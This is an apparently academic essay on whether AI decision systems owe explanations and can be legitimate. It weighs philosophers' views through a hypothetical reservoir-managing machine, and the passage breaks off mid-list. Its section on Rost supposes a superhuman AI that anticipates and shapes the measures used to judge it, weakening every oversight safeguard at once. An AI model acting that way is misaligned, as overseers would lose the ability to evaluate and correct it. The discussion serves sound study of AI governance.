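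Robodebt offers some support to each side. An auditor who compared a sample of debt notices with wage slips would have found the errors without an explanation of the formula. But with an explanation, the fruit picker could have contested her own notice immediately, because she knew when she had worked and the system lacked that information. Explanations are hard to replace when the people affected know the facts that the decision-maker got wrong. This is common enough on a river, where each farmer knows her own soil. Even if such cases were rare, that would be a doubtful reason to deny people a right to explanations. Every defendant has a right to see the evidence against them because nobody knows in advance which ones need to, even though most would be convicted fairly without seeing it.

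### When the criteria emerge during the decision

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, raise an objection that bears more directly on complex decisions. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation.

1. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that others can check it independently.
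2. In some settings nobody can lay down the criteria for a good decision in advance, and the decision-maker has to discover them.
3. In those settings, reliability and verifiability conflict with the accuracy of the decision.
4. Requiring full explanations, which they call "thick", would therefore make decisions systematically worse.
5. So the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to explanation.

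The argument depends mostly on the third step, and an invented example shows how the conflict might arise. A museum is hiring its first head of digital collections, and the panel starts by judging candidates on management experience, technical skill and publications. Halfway through the interviews, the panel members realise that the job will mostly involve persuading reluctant curators to share their records, and that one candidate would be superb at this. They appoint her. When a rejected candidate asks why, they tell him the truth, but he can't check it. Nobody scored the candidates on persuasiveness, and a panel that chose her only because they liked her might have given the same answer. If the museum required reasons that an outsider could verify, the panel would be safest keeping to its original three criteria, and the museum would get a worse head of collections.

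Cordasco and Véliz hold that the conflict arises in human decisions and has a structural analogue in AI systems. For the reservoir machine, it could arise over fairness between the towns above and below the dam. Fairness is one of the machine's twelve objectives, but nobody could list in advance everything that might prove unfair over 30 years. Suppose the machine learned from decades of complaints to recognise unfair patterns of releases very well. It might still have no accurate statement of its criterion that was simple enough for a board to check. If the board allowed only checkable criteria, such as equal volumes of water, the machine would have to ignore much of what it had learned.

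Vredenburgh could reply that people need only the rule and the main reasons for it, which is far less than a thick explanation. This works where a rule exists, but when the criteria emerge during the decision, there may be no settled rule to report. Where decision-makers have so much discretion that their rules reveal little about individual outcomes, Vredenburgh suggests giving people information about what causes good outcomes. That helps people plan but gives them little to use in an appeal.

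The conflict may also be milder than the argument requires. Judges also discover criteria as new kinds of cases reach them, and they publish what they find so that later parties can hold them to it. The museum panel could likewise write down its new criterion when it noticed it, and score everyone again. Some of the panel's insight would be lost in writing it down, but perhaps not much. Accuracy is also hard to measure here. Showing that the panel chooses better when it need not explain itself requires a standard for good choices, and the point of the example was that nobody had one beforehand. The museum may have one after a few years, when the new head has succeeded or failed, but a region may have to wait much longer to learn whether its machine got fairness right.

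Even a systematic loss of quality would not automatically defeat a right. Courts that exclude forced confessions probably convict fewer guilty people, but few people would abolish the exclusion for that reason. Vredenburgh's test is whether the loss is tolerable, which depends largely on its size and on who suffers it. Cordasco and Véliz themselves think that decision-makers sometimes owe thick explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. For example, if a river authority cuts off a farm's water under a statute, it may have to show that the statute permits this, whether or not the farmer could use the information.

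### Publicity and the power to govern

When someone controls a river, more is at stake than the farmer's own interest. Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return, and governing as settling and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Lazar asks what those with power use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Good results settle only the first question, so people still have reason to overthrow a wise and kindly dictator who achieves them.

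Lazar derives a publicity requirement from this. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them have the right to do so and are governing in the right way. Limits on power do little good if no one can tell whether the powerful observe them. Lazar holds that equality also requires publicity, because people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not stand in equal relations with them. The right to govern also depends on authorisation, which works somewhat like consent and is doubtful when people don't know what they are authorising.

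In Lazar's example, a town uses a computer to pick a hundred residents at random as special litter constables. The town tells only those residents and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. You cannot find out whether this person has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed.

On Lazar's account, those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals a decision affects. This makes the duty lighter in some respects than Vredenburgh's. Those in power need not explain every decision, provided they can do so when asked. They can often explain a decision system as a whole. If a public explanation would help an enemy or let people game the system, they can explain it privately to elected representatives.

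The duty is also lighter in content, because Lazar does not think it requires explaining the technical workings of a complex model. The public needs to know which rules the system applies and whether anyone altered them to suit the computer. It also needs to know what data went into the model and whether the system treats like cases alike, which investigators can test by changing a feature that ought to be irrelevant. It should be able to find out whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a decision, which value judgements the designers made, and who made each choice and on whose authority. For the reservoir, the public should be able to find out who set the weight on farming, who chose the discount factor, and whether a small error in the rainfall forecast could turn a low release into a high one. A board could understand all these answers without following a 30-year calculation.

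A more demanding item on Lazar's list is that the public should be able to tell that a system makes the right decisions for the right reasons, and that engineers should, where possible, build models that show how much each feature contributed. This may be feasible for a loan, but for a reservoir release that depends on dozens of later steps, it brings back much of the complexity that the other items avoid. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a system that falls short on this item can still do well on the others.

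The kidney queue shows where Lazar disagrees with Babic and colleagues, who think people can trust a justifiable and reliable model that nobody can explain. Lazar replies that a justification establishes only that a decision was acceptable, not how it was made or whether anyone had the authority to make it. Nor does a justification help when the decision was wrong, which may be when people need an explanation most. Both positions could be right, since they address different questions. A patient might have no complaint about a well-justified place in the queue, but the public would still have a serious one if a contractor had quietly rewritten the hospital's priorities.

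Lazar accepts that a patient may reasonably prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a well-understood one that works less well. Patients have evidence from trials, and they have grounds for trusting their doctors, who generally want what their patients want. These conditions often don't hold when officials or companies govern by computer. The farmers and the boat owners on the reservoir, for instance, want different things.

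### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes a more pessimistic argument. An algocracy is a system of government in which computer programs organise the information behind decisions and so structure what people can do within it, though officials may still sign the documents. Danaher focuses on opacity, leaving aside worries about privacy and secret data collection.

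The model for his argument is one that the philosopher David Estlund constructed about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best.

1. The legitimacy of public decision procedures depends on outcomes that people can judge independently of the procedure.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at telling which decisions lead to those outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
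4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority rests with an elite of the knowledgeable.

Estlund built this argument to resist its conclusion. He thinks legitimate power also needs a justification that the people subject to it can access and understand, and an elite may be unable to provide one. Danaher observes that governments may come to favour programs for their better results, the same reason someone might favour the elite.

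1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and lamps with lamps. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space, but workers can't find anything without its directions. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that government could gradually become like this as it adopts one efficient program after another, and that the change would be hard to reverse because of trade secrets, programs that learn their own rules, and layers of software built on top of one another.

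A central question is how much people must understand. Danaher argues that taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors a program uses to select people for audits. He thinks they need to know more than that it picks likely evaders, but don't need a very fine-grained account of the program. This is a stricter demand than most of Lazar's list, and a system could meet Lazar's requirements on rules, data and authority without satisfying Danaher.

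One possible response is to resist such systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also doubts that it is desirable, because programs help understaffed tax offices find evaders, and the revenue pays for public services. Programs might also treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although designers can build their own biases into them.

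The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems while preserving a role for people. Danaher examines four versions. Human review, which European data protection law already required for some automated decisions, fails if the reviewers can't interpret the program. If only experts can interpret it, they end up ruling in place of the algorithm. Drugs or implants that improve human thinking might narrow the gap between experts and everyone else, but modest improvements would not let anyone follow a calculation with billions of components. Equipping citizens with cameras and recorders to watch the authorities would give them more data but would not improve their understanding.

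The last version gives each person an algorithmic partner. Danaher notes that in the human-computer chess teams of the time, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. People may therefore learn to defer to their partners. Merging human minds with computers might avoid this, but he considers it speculative and suspects it would change people so much that the original concern for individual participation would no longer apply. He favours some combination of review and enhancement, but has little confidence that it will arrive in time.

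In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) disputes the link between opacity and illegitimacy in Danaher's first premise. Volkov argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to further violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. For example, if an opaque program that times traffic lights merely shortens journeys, its opacity seems harmless. But if it delays ambulances in poor districts and the residents can't find out, they have a grievance that the opacity helped produce.

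Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards of legitimacy for human government apply to them with less force. Critics of algocracy would then need a new basis for their objection, which could be the duties of the people who install the program. The minister who gives a reservoir machine control of the river still has duties to the farmers, even if the machine has none. She can't fulfil those duties if she has made it impossible to tell whether she has breached them. This argument preserves much of Danaher's conclusion but directs the objection at the officials who chose the opaque machine rather than at the machine itself.

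### The same standard for people and machines

According to the symmetry thesis, using a machine to make a decision does not in itself create a special duty to explain it. The duty depends on the decision, its justification and its effect on someone's life. A surgeon who phones a patient to announce an operation and hangs up without explaining why leaves the patient as uninformed as a program would. Defenders of the thesis add that purely automated decisions hardly exist, since people choose the data, set the thresholds and deploy the system. They base the duty to explain on a person's need to plan her life for her own reasons. In their view, the duty arises when she lacks knowledge that is important to her plans and some person or institution is responsible for providing it.

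The thesis can be used to lower the standard for machines or to raise it for people. Alex London does the first, arguing that people explain their own decisions badly, so nobody should demand better of AI. Vredenburgh does the second. Her argument covers any opaque bureaucracy, as the example of Josef K. suggests, and she thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people. Lazar answers arguments like London's by pointing out that officials can explain their decisions without insight into their own minds. They can report which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them, and someone can check what they report.

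Even if the same principles apply to humans and machines, the use of machines may bring heavier duties in practice. Lazar observes that the head of a company selling risk-scoring software can affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no single judge could do. Similarly, a machine that manages a river for 30 years has more power than any one engineer on a monthly shift. The heavier duties would then come from the amount of power, and a human official with equally lasting and extensive control would have them too.

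### Whether accuracy is enough

Some opponents of explanation put outcomes first. London argues that in medicine, where doctors often do not know why a treatment works, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one could leave diseases undiagnosed. In *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, replies with an argument that is also about outcomes. An AI system rarely makes an important decision alone. People usually have to accept or reject its output, so the system's accuracy may differ a good deal from the accuracy of the final decision.

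The experiments he collects support this. In one, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with a system that was right 86% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, people who were told that a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people who were told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Too much trust also causes problems. Among 181 professional recruiters assessing 44 candidates, those with an 85% accurate assistant spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

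It does not follow that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies the usual kinds, such as lists of the most important features, improved performance little or not at all. He adds that they did not help people predict the system's behaviour either, and infers that they failed to produce understanding. This is plausible, but it makes his thesis hard to refute, because whenever an explanation fails to help, he can say that it did not produce understanding. There is less evidence that explanations do help, though in a few studies, those designed to make an answer easier to check reduced overreliance. In a puzzle experiment, people who saw only a chatbot's answers kept trusting it after the answers got worse, and explanations seemed to reduce that risk.

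His other argument is that correcting mistakes over time requires knowing the reasons for decisions. A person who disputes the reasoning behind a decision, rather than the data, has to know what the reasoning was. Engineers also need to know why a system erred to fix it. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but most errors are subtler.

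An opponent might propose removing the human overseers. The systems in these experiments were modest, and if a machine is far more accurate than the people checking it, the simplest improvement may be to have them intervene less. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite the difficulties with oversight, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. But correction would still be needed, because even a very accurate machine can go wrong when circumstances change.

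Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from the final decision. He describes a program that suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests for patients who may have sepsis, and doctors then decide based on the tests. He also describes an insurer whose system pays clear claims automatically and passes the rest to employees. They assess those claims without the system's help, so every rejection comes from a person who can explain it.

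This arrangement works better for separate decisions than for linked ones. The insurer can divide its claims between machine and staff because one claim seldom depends on another. At the reservoir, an official who takes over halfway through a plan and makes decisions she can explain may do the same damage as the board did when it vetoed planner A's second release. Engineers could still use a machine to propose plans and run tests, then adopt a simpler plan that they understand, but they would have to give up whatever the simpler plan could not achieve.

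### What evidence could settle

How much people would lose by insisting on explanations is largely a factual question, and the answer probably varies by field. Buijsman cites several studies, including some on fraud detection and public policy, that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. These studies count against a universal tradeoff, but they do not refute Cordasco and Véliz unless they cover settings in which the criteria themselves have to be discovered. A better test would have two groups make decisions in such settings, require only one to give checkable reasons, and compare the results once the consequences are known. Researchers could do this for hiring within a few years, but for reservoirs they would have to rely on simulations, in which somebody has already chosen the criteria.

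The disagreement with Karlan and Kugelberg is partly factual too. Investigators could sample decisions that courts or agencies later reversed and check how many an audit would have caught without an explanation. If an audit would have caught nearly all of them, Vredenburgh's third premise would be hard to defend, at least for accountability. People would still disagree about how many uncaught injustices would justify a right to explanation.

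No experiment could settle the dispute between Lazar and those who care only about results. Both sides could agree on every fact about a reservoir machine, including that it outperforms all human managers, and still disagree about whether the region may give control of its river to something its citizens cannot hold to account. Nor could an experiment settle the dispute over Danaher's first premise, which Volkov challenges, because that dispute is about what legitimacy is. Evidence can still change how much is at stake. Someone who would accept a slightly worse harvest to keep self-government may reconsider on learning that the result would be a flood.

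## Can a decision be justified to people who cannot follow the reasons for it?

Suppose the reservoir machine orders a low release in March, and a farmer who loses a crop asks the minister to justify it. The minister believes there are excellent reasons for the release, but they involve twelve objectives and 30 years of consequences, more than anyone could hold in mind. The release may well be justified, in that the considerations favour it, but it is much less clear that anyone can justify it *to* the farmer.

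### Reasons that nobody could grasp

A consideration that the farmer could never grasp may not be a reason for her at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams's theory in *Internal and external reasons* (1979) suggests this, although he did not discuss machines. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with her existing desires, values, loyalties and projects, and she could discover the connection by deliberating well.

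People can be wrong about what reasons they have. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about, provided the missing fact bears closely enough on what they are doing. If the low release will stop the farmer's well from running dry in year 12, she may have a reason to welcome it before anyone tells her that it will.

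That reason would be easy to grasp, even though the calculation behind it is not. A release that is best only on balance, because of thousands of small gains and losses, is a harder case. Nobody could start from the farmer's concerns and work out that balance by deliberating. Williams deliberately leaves the limits of deliberation vague, but a calculation that nobody could perform seems to lie outside them. If so, his theory implies that the balance is not a reason for her, even if it is sound.

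Williams accepts that people sometimes act because an authority they trust tells them there is some reason to, without knowing what it is. He calls such cases secondary to the basic case, in which a person acts on a definite consideration. A patient who trusts her doctor relies on someone who can act on such a consideration, but when the minister trusts the machine, nobody is in that position.

A person can also lack the relevant motive. Williams uses Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he must join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, though he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if no sound deliberation would lead Owen to enlist, his family's claim that he has a reason to enlist is false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. By the same argument, a farmer who cared nothing for salmon, even after full reflection,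 would have no reason to give up water for them, though her neighbours could still call her selfish.

Externalists reply that some reasons do not depend on a person's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who will be in Israel in six months and will regret not knowing Hebrew. She seems to have a reason to study now, even if she doesn't yet care about that regret. If so, damage in year 25 can give a reason to a farmer who is indifferent to it. Externalism removes Williams's obstacle to reasons that lie beyond everyone's grasp, though it does not prove that such reasons are possible. The dispute is still open. John Brunero (2017) reviewed recent arguments for Williams's side and found none of them sufficient.

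Even if externalism is true, it gives the minister little to tell the farmer. Williams suspected that talk of external reasons was often bluff. Externalists can answer that they check their claims about reasons against an account of what is valuable. But if nobody can check them, a minister with no reasons can make the same announcement as one with excellent reasons, and the farmer can't tell the two apart.

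### Principles no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory is about what people can justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. Applying the test means comparing the burdens a principle would place on people in various positions with the burdens of the alternatives. Someone can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her heavily and an alternative would burden nobody else as much. Her refusal alone does not show that rejection is reasonable, because people also refuse out of stubbornness or greed.

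Since the test applies to principles, the farmer need not assess the March release itself. She can instead judge the principle that an authority may follow any plan its machine recommends, even if nobody can assess the plan. She has a strong objection to this principle, because she could lose her farm through an error or favouritism and never find out. An alternative that required independent tests, a cap on losses, and compensation would protect her and place only a modest burden on everyone else. She can understand both the objection and the alternative without following the machine's calculation.

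The safer principle is harder to judge. The towns might complain that the cap on farm losses leaves them exposed to floods, and how strong that complaint is depends on how many floods the cap would cause. If only the machine can estimate that number, there may be a correct answer to whether the towns can reasonably reject the cap, but nobody can find it without relying on the machine. People can still accept or reject the principle, but any agreement they reach would hardly be informed.

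### Three standards for public reasons

Theorists of public reason set a similar test for laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states it, a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. The entry distinguishes three standards for which reasons may count.

| Standard | What others must be able to see | Example on the river |
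|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | The reason is justified for the person who offers it, by her own standards | A farmer opposes Sunday releases because of her church's teaching |
| Accessible | The reason is justified for her by standards that everyone shares | A biologist cites evidence that a release would help the wetlands, and others think farms matter more |
| Shareable | The reason is justified for everyone by shared standards | The towns need enough drinking water |

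If no one can follow a machine's reasons, they fail even the weakest test for justifying a decision, because nobody can see that they are justified by anyone's standards. Reasons that are only difficult to follow may do better. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Badano and Bonotti, 2019) defends the use of science that most citizens can't follow. It argues that such science is accessible in principle, because a lawyer or a history teacher with normal abilities could have studied climate science instead and then checked for herself whether the scientists had made any gross mistake.

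They limit this to what lies within normal human capacities. Einstein's physics could not supply reasons for Newton, who had no way to learn it, but it can supply them for a history teacher today, who could learn it. A reservoir plan would therefore qualify if a well-trained engineer could follow it, but not if nobody could follow it even after a lifetime of study. A plan that a hundred specialists could check in pieces falls between these cases, because each piece would be accessible in principle but nobody could have learned to understand the whole.

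Following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, Badano and Bonotti also distinguish between agreeing on a list of values, on a rough order of priority among them, and on the exact rates at which to trade one for another. If public reason required agreement on exact rates, it would leave hardly anything to disagree about. The region might therefore agree on the machine's twelve objectives and on putting drinking water before boating, while continuing to argue about how many fish a megawatt is worth. The machine still needs exact rates to choose a plan. On this account, those rates need not be the ones everybody would choose, as long as they involve no gross error, such as giving an important value hardly any weight.

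People might also endorse the same plan for different reasons. Farmers might accept it for its irrigation and the towns for its flood safety, so nobody would need to understand all of it. This works well if everyone gains, but a farmer who loses out needs a reason to accept the loss, and that reason is likely to involve the tradeoffs she can't follow.

It is often easier to give a reason for relying on a machine than to explain the reasons behind its decisions. "It has managed the river better than our engineers did for ten years" appeals to ordinary evidence that nearly everyone can understand. Da Silva defends medical AI on similar grounds, arguing that public reason does not require strong explainability when rigorous performance tests and administrative bodies can check a system's accuracy and safety. This argument depends on the quality of the tests, and it supports relying on the machine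 in general more than it supports a particular decision such as the March release.

### Consent by a better-informed self

The minister might say that the farmer would agree if she understood. Many philosophers base justification on such hypothetical consent, because actual people withhold consent out of ignorance or spite. In Michael Smith's careful account, a person has a reason to do whatever a better-informed, fully rational version of herself would want her *actual* self to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he might hit the winner with his racket. A fully rational version of him would be calm enough to cross the court and shake hands, but would advise the angry player to stay where he is.

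The ideal farmer would likewise know the real farmer's circumstances, and might advise her to accept the low release. But to give this advice, the ideal farmer would have to follow the 30-year calculation, which no human can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt full rationality makes sense for finite and fallible creatures. They also argue that the more philosophers improve the ideal person, the less reason the real person may have to care what she recommends.

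Some theorists therefore prefer a moderately idealized farmer, who has adequate information and reasons decently. She is similar enough to the real farmer to speak for her, but she can't follow the plan either. The minister also has to find out what the idealized farmer would say. If only the machine can work that out, her consent adds nothing to its recommendation.

### Deferring to a reliable adviser

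People often follow good advice without understanding it. Joseph Raz's theory of authority explains why this can be legitimate. It holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them (summarised in Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). They don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record.

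The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that people need more than a correct answer when the advice is moral. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and learns from a trustworthy friend that it is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor does not understand why it is wrong. To understand, she would have to be able to explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Hills argues that people need such understanding to act well for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

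Suppose the minister correctly believes, on the machine's advice, that flooding the lakeshore for a third year running would be unfair. She can't tell the residents why two years were acceptable, or judge whether the same limit should protect the towns below the dam. Her inability to explain the advice would matter much less if it were about rainfall, since nobody expects a minister to be a hydrologist.

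The residents care more about dry houses than about the minister's moral development, and a mediocre minister with excellent advice could treat them better than a wise one without it. But she also needs to be able to explain a moral judgement when someone holds her to account, so her lack of understanding is a problem for them as well. If she could have chosen a simpler policy whose fairness she was able to defend, she cannot excuse that lack by pointing out that no human could have understood the machine's judgement.

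Babic and colleagues are also reluctant to let machines make moral judgements, at least at present. They argue that a machine could find out what most people believe is right, but that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it.

### Justifying the rule instead of the decision

The minister could instead justify the arrangement under which the machine decides. Public reason theorists already disagree about what needs justifying. John Rawls required public justification for constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, while others require it for individual laws.

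In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials could justify: the decision in an individual case, the rule the algorithm follows, the choice of what the system should optimise, how well its designers trained it to do so, and its effects on society. Pamuk would concentrate on the last three. A child protection program might rate a child as high-risk because of a parent's postcode or shopping habits. The parent could learn this and still not understand why the rating was appropriate. But officials can defend the program's purpose and how it distributes benefits and burdens, and citizens can dispute what they say.

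The parties to a dispute may also disagree about whose standards should decide it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) describes a bank that automatically refuses a loan and defends its system to the applicant. If the bank's standards prevail, accountability may become a formality. If the applicant's prevail, someone with unusual views could block even an accurate and ethical system. Binns proposes appealing to principles that all reasonable people can accept. Pamuk objects that this makes citizens passive recipients of justifications, and would instead let a government defend partisan choices as long as the public could contest them. In the river example, a governing party could then give farming more weight than its opponents would, provided they could challenge the choice and make the party answer for it.

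Both approaches let the minister say something that people can assess, but neither shows that a particular release is justified. A taxpayer who accepts the tax code may still want to know whether her bill follows it. Similarly, the farmer can endorse the rule and still have an unanswered complaint if nobody can tell whether the March release served the objectives the region approved.

The minister can't avoid this problem by defending the whole plan at once. Gaus holds that laws should be justified separately when they have little effect on one another, such as a smoking ban and a corn subsidy. Monthly releases strongly affect one another, so his approach suggests judging them together, but the whole plan is even harder to assess than a single release.

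### Justifiable without being explainable

Babic and colleagues would ask the minister only for a justification. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply after the decision. Their test is whether there is an acceptable ethical case for how a system distributes benefits and harms.

They illustrate this with a queue of 100 kidney patients. The 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, and the 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health. An algorithm gives the white patients the first 50 places, and Tom, one of the Black patients, is in place 57. It is hard to see what could justify this order, and people can notice the problem without inspecting the software.

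Explanation is harder to leave out than this suggests, as another of Babic and colleagues' examples shows. During a flu outbreak, doctors treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are refused treatment four times as often as white patients. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the doctors' methods miss illness more often in Black patients. So the justification depends partly on what caused the disparity. Investigators could find that out by examining the patients who were turned away, without knowing how any software worked, but they would still be looking for an explanation.

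Someone must also be able to check the normative reasons. Babic and colleagues say that justifications should be accessible, but admit that decision-makers can invent false ones. They value justifications partly as a check on power, because a stated reason gives other people something to challenge. That check is weak if the reasons are too entangled for anyone to weigh, as they may be for a 30-year river plan but not for a kidney queue, which involves only a few considerations.

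The proposal can still help if the minister claims only that the plan is permissible, not that it is the best one available. The region could require that no town's drinking water falls below a fixed minimum and that no farm loses more than a set amount without compensation, then let the machine choose among the plans that meet these limits. People could understand the limits and check whether the chosen plan met them. The minister would then have a good answer if the farmer asked whether the plan treated her acceptably. But if the farmer asked why another permissible plan that would have saved her crop was not adopted, the minister could cite only her own trust in the machine's choice.

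### Authority beyond human understanding

Rost examines the extreme case, an AI system far more capable than any human institution across most areas of government. Rost assumes favourable conditions in which the system tries to do its job, the law confines it to a specific task (such as checking that countries comply with a treaty), and human institutions can suspend it and must regularly renew its authority.

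Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools for reading the system might remove, from incomprehensibility, which would remain even if people could inspect all of its reasoning. A judge's 200-page opinion may be exhausting, but a diligent reader could follow it. Rost concludes that public reason fails if the system's reasoning involves operations that human minds can't perform, because citizens then can't assess its justifications.

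Raz's appeal to an authority's record is also hard to apply here. The system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also be able to anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Its legitimacy depends on independent evaluation, which requires good measures, but people may be unable to tell without the system's help whether the measures still capture what they care about.

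Ordinary institutions still function when people only partly understand their decisions, because they have other safeguards. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can question its leaders, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability weakens all these safeguards at once, because each depends on overseers being able to evaluate performance.

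One objection is that the framework assumes its conclusion, because any framework that requires people to understand their rulers will rule out a ruler defined as beyond their understanding. Rost replies that the framework does not guarantee rejection, since it gives mixed results for existing institutions, including central banks and emergency powers. This answers the objection for the framework as a whole, but not for public reason, where the failure follows almost directly from the definition. The argument that safeguards fail together is more informative, because it also applies to less capable systems whose overseers are falling behind.

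Rost also expects that a system whose advantage comes from superhuman reasoning would lose that advantage if people limited it to reasons they could follow. This is not always true, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a lock's combination may take thousands of attempts, but anyone can confirm it by opening the door. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess the results. It might then be allowed to balance a power grid, where failures show up within seconds, but not to plan flood defences for the next fifty years.

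## What can a simplified explanation accomplish?

A board that cannot understand a fifty-year flood plan can ask for a simplified explanation, which omits or approximates some of what determined the plan so that a person can follow it. Parts of the explanation will be incomplete or false, so it fails Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy. But scientists routinely rely on partly false accounts and learn a good deal from them.

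### Understanding from models that are partly false

A physicist who calculates how fast a sledge runs downhill may pretend there is no friction. Philosophers call such a deliberate misrepresentation an idealisation. The philosophers of science Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik hold that idealised models can give people genuine understanding. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) extends this view to machine decisions.

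On Fleisher's account, understanding is partly an ability. A person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about causal patterns (roughly, what would change if something else changed) and can use that information. Someone who understood why the reservoir machine released little water in March could predict what it would have done with a fuller lake. Understanding also comes in degrees. Students of Newton's mechanics understand to some extent why objects fall, although the theory is strictly false, and a physicist who works on general relativity has a better understanding of why they fall.

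Many explanation programs build a small, simple model of the large one. One well-known program, LIME, explains one decision at a time. For the March release, it would give the machine many slightly altered situations, with a fuller lake or a drier forecast, and record whether the machine chose a high or a low release in each. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to these results, counting the situations closest to the real one most heavily. If the lake's level had a large weight in the sum, people would infer that it strongly influenced the machine's choice. Fleisher argues in *Idealization and Explainable AI* that this kind of method helps non-technical people because it drops causally unimportant features and highlights important ones. The best simplification depends on the audience.

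Critics call these explanations rationalisations. The small model works quite differently from the large one and sometimes gives a different answer, so they doubt that anyone can understand the large model by studying the small one. Babic, writing earlier with other co-authors, called the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold". Fleisher replies that people learn from scientific models even though these also work differently from what they represent and get some cases wrong. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that scientists have not traditionally required strict truth, but wants to separate idealisations from explanations that deceive.

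Some philosophers think an idealised model's falsehoods only make it convenient, and that any understanding comes from its true parts. A board can use a simplified explanation without settling this, since both sides agree that the model must get something important right. The comparison with physics is weaker in another respect, because physicists know roughly where Newton's theory breaks down, such as near the speed of light. The board would need to know the same about its explanation, since a small model fitted to an ordinary March may be useless in a drought.

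A simplified explanation can still expose a basic fault in a program. Fleisher recounts how LIME, an explanation method, revealed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the pictures, because the training pictures of wolves happened to contain it. People could see that this was a mistake without a complete account of the network, and anyone who doubted the finding could have tested the program on a picture of a husky in the snow. Similarly, a loan applicant who learned that a bank's program gave great weight to her gender could contest the use of that factor.

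The stated factor has to be one that influenced the decision. Fleisher gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant it refused her because her income was too low, when it actually refused her for another reason. The bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation, even if low income would have been a good reason to refuse.

### How to explain a tradeoff

A list of important factors might show the farmer that irrigation and electricity both influenced the March release, but not how much irrigation the machine gave up for how much electricity. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, devised a method for explaining such tradeoffs. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of decisions made step by step under uncertainty.) Their example is a robot that delivers packages in a building and tries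 to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and avoid intruding on people. If it drives at full speed past obstacles, it may hit one, and the shortest route may run through private areas.

The robot's planner gives each objective a weight and picks the route with the lowest weighted total cost. A second program then builds the explanation in four steps.

1. It works out the chosen route's expected total for each objective separately, for example a travel time of 10 minutes and 0.8 collisions.
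2. For each objective in turn, it looks for the best other route that does noticeably better on that objective. If there is none, it reports that the chosen route already has the best possible value.
3. It subtracts the totals to find what the robot would gain and lose by switching to the other route.
4. It puts the results into a ready-made sentence, which states the gain, the loss and the robot's refusal to accept the loss for the sake of the gain.

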